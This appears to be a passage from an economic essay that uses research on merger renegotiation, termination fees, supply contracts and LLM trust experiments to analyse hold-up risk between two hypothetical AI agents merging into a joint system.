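Yao and colleagues suggest that renegotiable contracts might work better between agents that deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect. Experiments with simpler games give this some support. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), models played a trust game that could end after any round. Most models earned their highest average payoff when the game was expected to last about 13 rounds, and cooperation was also near its peak at that length. Games with a longer expected length helped some models and hurt others.

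The models also varied widely in how often they betrayed a partner that had just cooperated. In this game, a betrayed partner loses one round's payoff and can retaliate in the next round. In the handover, A would have much more at risk and no next round in which to respond.

Reputation can support cooperation even when the same two agents rarely meet again. In an experiment described in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), self-interested language-model agents could give to one another and gossip about how others had behaved. The gossip sustained cooperation when agents read each other's messages before deciding what to do. No investment was specific to one partner, and the agents remained in a population that could remember them, unlike two agents that shut down after merging.

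*M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of tests of AI agents' social behaviour, includes a loan game that is closer to A's problem. The lender hands over money, the borrower repays or defaults, and they repeat this eight times. The game would test hold-up in a continuing relationship if the borrower could also demand easier terms after receiving the money.

If A cannot rely on repetition or reputation, it might try to judge directly whether B is trustworthy. Asking is probably a poor method. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to make one copy of a model trust another through friendly conversation, a prepared script or instructions describing an existing relationship. They then measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and tests of how easily the second copy could persuade the first.

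The questionnaire answers had little relation to the other measures, or a strongly negative one. For example, GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner after a few friendly exchanges, but Buyl and colleagues suspect it was mostly being agreeable. The models were generally willing to invest, but mainly when the stakes were low and nothing had made them distrustful. The investor in such a game sends money before learning how much will come back, so the money is sunk, but the two sides have no agreed terms that the recipient could reopen.

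All three ways of building trust also made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old, and later models may be more resistant. If they are not, a long and friendly collaboration could make A more willing to accept B's reasons for changing the terms, just when A has the most to lose from the change.

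## Evidence from firms: supply relationships and corporate mergers

Companies that agree to merge face a waiting period much like A's. They sign an agreement that fixes the price, but the buyer pays and takes control only at closing, usually several months later. In the meantime, shareholders vote, competition authorities review the deal, and the buyer may still be raising money. Both companies also start preparing for the merger, and one of them may come to regret the terms.

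The target, the company the buyer has agreed to acquire, is usually in A's position. It may reshape its business to suit the buyer while the buyer can still try to leave or lower the price. The comparison with A and B is imperfect because companies can sue each other. But there are public records of thousands of corporate mergers, and nobody has yet observed a merger of AI agents.

### A right to leave that encourages investment

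Most merger agreements contain a material adverse change clause, which lets the buyer cancel without penalty if something seriously damages the target before closing, such as the loss of a major customer or the discovery that it misreported its accounts. Under hold-up theory, such a clause appears dangerous for the target, because the buyer can demand a lower price by threatening to cancel.

Gilson and Schwartz (2004), in *Understanding MACs*, argue that a material adverse change (MAC) clause can encourage synergy investments, which make the two companies worth more together but which no contract can specify. A target that is certain of the full price has little reason to make these investments. If the clause lets the buyer leave when the combination turns out to be worth too little, the target has to invest to keep the buyer in the deal.

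Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is worth 100 alone and the buyer has agreed to pay 125. The target will be worth 135 to the buyer if it spends 18 preparing for the merger, but only 105 if it doesn't. If the buyer backs out, the two can still bargain over a new price with equal power.

| When the buyer may leave | Target's net payoff if it prepares | Target's payoff if it does not | Result |
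|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 107 | 125 | The target would not prepare, so the buyer refuses to sign |
| Only if the target has not prepared | 107 | 102.5 | The target prepares |
| At any time | 99.5 | 102.5 | The target does not prepare |

A clause that lets the buyer leave only if the target is unprepared protects investment. It works like the option contract for A and B, in which B decides whether to merge after seeing what A has built. If the buyer can leave at any time, the hold-up problem returns, because the buyer can threaten to abandon a well-prepared target and negotiate the price down to 117.5.

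Companies limit this danger by listing events that don't count as adverse changes, such as a recession or an industry-wide downturn. Gilson and Schwartz explain these exclusions as a way to make the buyer bear risks that neither side can influence. Each exclusion also removes an excuse the buyer could use to renegotiate the price.

The clauses nevertheless remain vague, and lawyers have often urged companies to replace them with precise thresholds for revenue or share price. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that vagueness can be useful because it makes lawsuits expensive. In the example, a target that the buyer abandons could sue for 25, the difference between the agreed price and the target's value as a separate company. Suppose a lawsuit costs the target 10, and its chance of winning is 80 per cent if it prepared for the merger but only 20 per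 cent if it did not. A prepared target would expect to gain 20 − 10 = 10 by suing, while an unprepared one would expect to lose 5. The buyer can therefore safely abandon only an unprepared target, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make the target prepare, without anyone going to court.

With these numbers, this works only if the target can recover between 12.5 and 50. If the agreement limited damages to 10, even a prepared target would not sue, and the buyer could leave whenever it liked.

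### Renegotiation in 844 mergers

Denis and Macias (2010), in *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, studied 844 acquisitions announced between 1998 and 2005 in which one listed American company agreed to buy another. The average deal took 4.5 months to complete, and 91.4 per cent of the agreements contained a material adverse change clause. The companies completed 87.3 per cent of the deals. They renegotiated 92 deals (10.9 per cent), 27 of which still failed.

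Denis and Macias read the companies' filings to find out why the companies had changed the merger terms. An adverse event was the direct cause in 50 of the 92 cases. The price fell by 15 per cent on average when the event affected the target, and rose by 13 per cent when it affected the buyer. The increase was probably because many buyers paid in their own shares, which had become less valuable. Since prices moved in both directions, the changes look more like adjustments to new circumstances than like buyers exploiting targets.

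The wording of the clause also seemed to matter. Deals were about 2 percentage points less likely to be renegotiated for each additional exclusion, a large difference when only about 11 per cent of deals are renegotiated. This is what one would expect if the right to leave gives buyers leverage. But companies might also agree on fewer exclusions when a deal is riskier, and riskier deals would need more renegotiation anyway.

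Denis and Macias used share prices to separate these explanations. After an announcement, the target's shares usually trade below the agreed price, and a wider gap suggests that investors have more doubts about the deal. On the day after the announcement, the typical gap was 5.2 per cent for agreements with many exclusions and 8.5 per cent for those with few. Each exclusion narrowed the gap by about 0.9 percentage points in the 343 deals whose agreements were already public, but the relationship did not appear in the 468 deals whose agreements were still unpublished. If investors were reacting only to the general riskiness of the deal, it should have appeared in both groups.

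Investors therefore seem to think exclusions make a deal more secure. Buyers also paid for the freedom to withdraw, offering an average of 47 per cent above the target's earlier share price when the agreement had few exclusions and 41 per cent when it had many. Denis and Macias acknowledge that some unobserved factor could explain both the price and the clause, since the companies negotiate them together.

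None of this shows that buyers exploited a sunk investment. In the earlier example, suppose a change in regulation lowers the prepared target's value to the buyer from 135 to 115 but leaves its standalone value at 100. The buyer won't pay the agreed 125, and if the two sides split the remaining gain equally, the new price is 107.5. The cut from 125 to 115 is needed to save the deal, while the further cut to 107.5 comes from the buyer's bargaining position. Denis and Macias could observe the total price change but not its two parts, and they had no measure of what the target had spent on preparing.

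### How often buyers force the price down

A much larger study suggests that successful attempts to cut the price are rare. *How Deals Die* (Lin and Ricks, 2026) covers the outcomes of 5,058 agreements to buy listed American companies, signed between 1996 and 2020 and each worth at least $100 million.

| Outcome | Share of deals |
|---|---|
| Completed on the original terms | 89.7% |
| Completed at a higher price | 2.6% |
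| Completed at a lower price | 1.1% |
| Target left for a better offer | 1.9% |
| Target withdrew for another reason | 0.9% |
| Buyer withdrew | 1.8% |
| Both sides withdrew, or regulators blocked the deal | 1.9% |

Only 3.7 per cent of these deals closed at a changed price, whereas 7.7 per cent of the deals in Denis and Macias's sample closed on revised terms. Denis and Macias counted changes to any negotiated term and covered a shorter period that included the collapse of the dot-com boom. Lin and Ricks also found serious errors in the commercial database that both studies started from. It included hostile bids that never became agreements, and nearly half of the price cuts it recorded in completed deals had not happened. Denis and Macias checked renegotiations against the filings, so the false price cuts should have affected their results less. The 2013 published version of their paper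 used 755 deals, 94 per cent of which closed.

Some of the price cuts look much more like hold-up than the average renegotiation does. In 2022 the investment firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy the software company Anaplan for $66 a share, or $10.7 billion in total. Technology companies then lost much of their market value, and Thoma Bravo accused Anaplan of breaking the agreement by overpaying new employees by about $32 million. Anaplan disagreed, but it accepted $63.75 a share to avoid a long lawsuit. Lin and Ricks describe the alleged breach as legally flimsy but useful as a threat. The luxury group LVMH also obtained a 2.6 per cent discount on the jeweller Tiffany after the COVID-19 pandemic hurt Tiffany's sales.

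Anaplan gave up 3.4 per cent of the agreed price, whereas B's demand for an even split would reduce A's share by about 17 per cent. The source of the leverage also differed, since a dispute can damage a target by unsettling its staff and customers even if it has made no investment specific to the buyer.

Buyers withdrew or obtained a lower price in 2.9 per cent of deals, and falling values explain some of those cases. This suggests that hold-up is uncommon in signed mergers between companies that courts can protect. But a count of broken deals misses targets that expected hold-up and so prepared less or refused to sign.

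Longer contracts do not seem to have helped much. Merger agreements more than doubled in length over about three decades, but the share of deals that failed to close on the original terms stayed at roughly 9 per cent in calm periods and 12 per cent in turbulent ones. This fits the finding that AI agents gained little from adding clauses to their contracts. But companies may have needed longer contracts just to keep up with new risks.

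A shorter wait before closing might do more to preserve the original terms. Some buyers first offer to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders and complete the merger afterwards, which usually saves time. These deals closed on the original terms 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent for other mergers. Buyers cut the price in 0.3 per cent of these deals, compared with 1.3 per cent of the others. Companies may choose the faster method for simpler deals, and Lin and Ricks do not claim that speed caused the difference.

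### Termination fees and lock-ups

Many merger agreements also require a company to pay if it leaves, which gives some evidence on hostages. The target pays an ordinary termination fee if it accepts a better offer. A lock-up option lets the buyer purchase some of the target's shares or assets at a fixed price, so a rival that wins the bidding gets less for its money. Both protect the buyer. To protect itself, the target needs a reverse termination fee, which the buyer pays if it fails to complete the deal. This fee is the closest equivalent to a hostage from B.

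A termination fee owed by the target does not stop a sufficiently good rival offer. In 2019 the oil company Anadarko agreed to a $33 billion merger with Chevron, and Occidental then offered about 20 per cent more. Anadarko paid Chevron a $1 billion fee and merged with Occidental. The fee compensated Chevron, but it was far too small to outweigh an improvement of more than $6 billion. An outsider may even pay the fee, as Tyson did when it bought the food company Hillshire in 2014 and funded the $163 million that Hillshire owed for abandoning its agreement to buy Pinnacle Foods. Likewise, B could give up a hostage without losing anything if another agent wanted to merge with it enough to compensate B for the loss.

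Earlier researchers found that deals with termination fees were more likely to be completed. Lin and Ricks object that these studies usually treated all failed deals alike, even though a fee charged to the target can't affect a buyer's decision to leave. Companies that are more committed to a deal may also be more willing to agree to a fee. The United Kingdom's 2011 ban on such fees offers a better test, and Restrepo and Subramanian (2017) found that completion rates did not change after it. British deals apparently did not need these fees to be completed, although the ban provides little evidence about hostages given by buyers.

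The best evidence on buyers comes from private equity firms, which buy companies mainly with borrowed money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, their agreements often let them leave a deal for any reason by paying a modest reverse termination fee. *Merger Deal Tightness* describes such a fee as the price of an option. If a target has lost 15 per cent of its value and the fee is 3 per cent of the purchase price, the buyer gains by paying the fee and leaving. It can also threaten to leave unless it gets a discount.

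Lin and Ricks found that private equity buyers withdrew from or cut the price of 41 of the 355 deals they signed between 1996 and 2007 (11.5 per cent), but only 4 of the 400 they signed from 2008 to 2020. In the meantime, targets had insisted on larger fees and removed the cheap exits. The economy was also stronger for much of the later period, which must explain part of the improvement. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because all but one of these buyers completed their pending deals after the pandemic began in 2020. The size of the forfeit probably mattered too, as it does for B.

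### Partners that stop cooperating

A company that regrets agreeing to a merger can also quietly work against it. After the insurer Anthem agreed to buy its rival Cigna for about $48 billion, Cigna's chief executive realised he would not lead the combined company. A Delaware court later found that Cigna's leaders obstructed Anthem's attempts to satisfy the competition authorities and took positions in court that supported the government's case against the merger. The court concluded that Cigna had contributed to the merger's failure but that the government would have blocked the deal anyway.

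B could do the same by running tests slowly or withholding help that only it could give. A might find this harder to prove than an open demand for new terms, and a contract that fixed the shares would not prevent it.

Many corporate mergers disappoint after they close, but this is weak evidence of hold-up. Banal-Estañol and Seldeslachts (2009), in *Merger Failures*, cite an estimate that 43 per cent of merged firms earned lower profits than comparable firms that had not merged. They explain such failures without renegotiation. In their model, two partners share the profits equally, but each bears the cost of its own work to combine the businesses. Each also has private information about how much the merger could yield. A partner that expects a moderate gain may agree to merge while planning to do nothing, because it expects the other to do the work. If both partners do this, the merger goes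 ahead and fails.

The form of payment may also affect whether both sides work on integration. *One-Way Versus Two-Way Postacquisition Integration Efforts* (Banal-Estañol, 2025) links cash payments to mergers in which the buyer does all the integration work, because the target's owners no longer have a financial interest in the result. Payment in shares gives both sides a reason to contribute. Compromise terms between AI agents work in the same way, since the joint system partly serves each agent's goals. The agents could still free-ride on each other during a long period of joint construction, but not after they shut down.

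### General Motors and Fisher Body

Supply relationships can last for decades, which gives the parties many more chances to reopen their terms. The most famous and most disputed example is the one between General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of Fisher and agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This commitment protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment to make those bodies. The contract set the price at Fisher's costs plus 17.6 per cent, with limits based on what other customers paid. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

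Klein and colleagues argued in 1978 that the contract, which protected Fisher's investment, had exposed General Motors to hold-up. Demand for closed cars grew much faster than the companies had expected, and the price formula became very favourable to Fisher. Klein and colleagues also said that Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. Klein later explained that Fisher could profit from its own inefficiency, because under the formula it would receive $117.60 for every extra $100 it spent on labour or transport, and General Motors had promised not to buy its closed bodies elsewhere.

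Three articles published in 2000 challenged this story using historical records. Ronald Coase found that Fisher had built plants close to General Motors' factories. He also thought hold-up unlikely when General Motors already owned most of Fisher's shares and the Fisher brothers held senior positions in both companies. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber described a relationship based largely on trust, and argued that General Motors wanted closer coordination of production and a secure supply of bodies.

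Robert Freeland agreed that General Motors did not buy Fisher to escape hold-up. He argued that the company wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, whose skills it could not easily replace, and that full ownership made it more dependent on them. Klein defended the hold-up explanation but concentrated on a narrower dispute over a body plant in Flint, Michigan.

The critics seriously weakened the original account, especially its claim about where Fisher built its plants. The case is no longer good evidence that hold-up causes firms to merge, though the contract still shows how a fixed formula can fail when demand changes. Freeland's version illustrates why control of the joint system would not help A if A still needed B to run it.

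### Coal contracts, car parts and printed pens

Larger studies don't depend on one disputed history. Paul Joskow (1987) examined nearly 300 coal contracts between American electric utilities and mines. Some power stations stood beside a mine and could hardly get coal from anywhere else, while others could choose among many suppliers. If companies use long contracts to protect specific investments, the stations beside mines should have longer contracts.

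Joskow found this pattern. He also found that contracts were longer for larger annual quantities of coal and in the western United States, where utilities had fewer alternative suppliers and often designed their boilers for a particular kind of coal. The parties evidently made longer commitments when a breakdown would cost them more. But Joskow studied the length of contracts, so his results do not show how much hold-up the longer contracts prevented.

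Other researchers have studied when companies make something themselves instead of buying it. Kirk Monteverde and David Teece (1982) compared 133 car components used by General Motors and Ford. The companies were more likely to make a component in-house if it had required more engineering work, which tends to give a supplier knowledge that its competitors lack. Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade (2007) reviewed many such studies and found that specific investment was fairly consistently associated with integration, as Williamson's theory predicts.

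The review found much less direct evidence on Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory of ownership. To test it, a researcher has to know how ownership would change each side's return on a little more investment, and company records rarely show this. The evidence therefore supports giving one party control when investments are specific, but it is less useful for deciding whether that party should be A or B. Companies also choose their investments and their organisation together, so a third factor could influence both.

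Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar ran a field experiment in which they sent buyers to pen wholesalers in Chennai, India, and randomly varied how specific the orders were, from plain pens to pens printed with one customer's logo. Wholesalers asked for larger upfront payments when the order was more specific. Because the type of order was random, the difference is good evidence that ordinary traders foresee hold-up and protect themselves against it.

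Advance payment did not help A in the original example, because A could keep the money without doing the work. A wholesaler has a shop and a reputation in the local market, so taking deposits and delivering nothing would soon ruin its business. The deposit covers the cost of printing if the customer later refuses to pay. B could safely pay A in advance only if A had a similar reason to deliver.

### Weak courts and agents with no court

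Firms in countries with weaker contract enforcement are in a situation closer to that of AI agents. Arthur Blouin and Rocco Macchiavello (2019) studied coffee mills that had borrowed against contracts to sell their coffee to foreign buyers. When the world price rose unexpectedly, mills that had promised to sell at a fixed price became more likely to default, while those whose price followed the market did not. They estimated that about half of defaults were deliberate. This shows that many businesses will abandon agreed terms when they gain enough and expect little punishment, although the mills did so because their outside options had improved, not to exploit a sunk investment.

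Solar power in India provides a clearer case of hold-up. Almost all of a solar farm's cost is sunk, and the state-owned utility that buys its electricity may pay late or try to reopen the contract. Nicholas Ryan (2021) found that developers demanded higher prices from states with poor payment records. The risk raised prices less when a central government agency acted as an intermediary between the developer and the state. A buyer that developers don't trust therefore pays more even before any project goes wrong, much as B loses a profitable merger when A refuses to invest.

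Nearly all the protections that companies use depend on someone who can enforce them. When Elon Musk tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter in 2022, Twitter sued him, and he eventually completed the deal at the original price. Without a court to enforce its agreement with A, B could walk away. If human companies own A and B and answer to the same courts, the evidence from mergers applies fairly directly. Otherwise, A can rely only on arrangements that B cannot undo after A has invested.

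For instance, B would have to replace a termination fee with a deposit, paid in advance to an independent holder. Private equity firms' behaviour before 2008 suggests that B would mostly treat a small deposit as a fee for reopening the terms.

One weakness of deposits is that A might pretend to have built its component and claim the money. Choi and Triantis's argument about costly lawsuits could help with this. Suppose B deposits 12.5, which A can claim if the merger fails by paying 3 for an independent inspection that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A expects to gain 0.9 × 12.5 − 3 = 8.25 from a genuine claim but to lose 1.75 from a false one (0.1 × 12.5 − 3 = −1.75), so it won't make a false claim. With equal bargaining, the threat of a genuine claim raises A's share of the joint system from 60 to 69.75. After its cost of 25, A has 44.75, so it does better by investing than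 by staying alone with 40.

The inspector would still have to be honest and able to release the deposit against B's wishes. The central agency in India could reassure developers because it had its own money and would need their trust for later projects. A guarantor for A and B would need similar reasons to pay A rather than side with B, and A would have to check those reasons before starting work.
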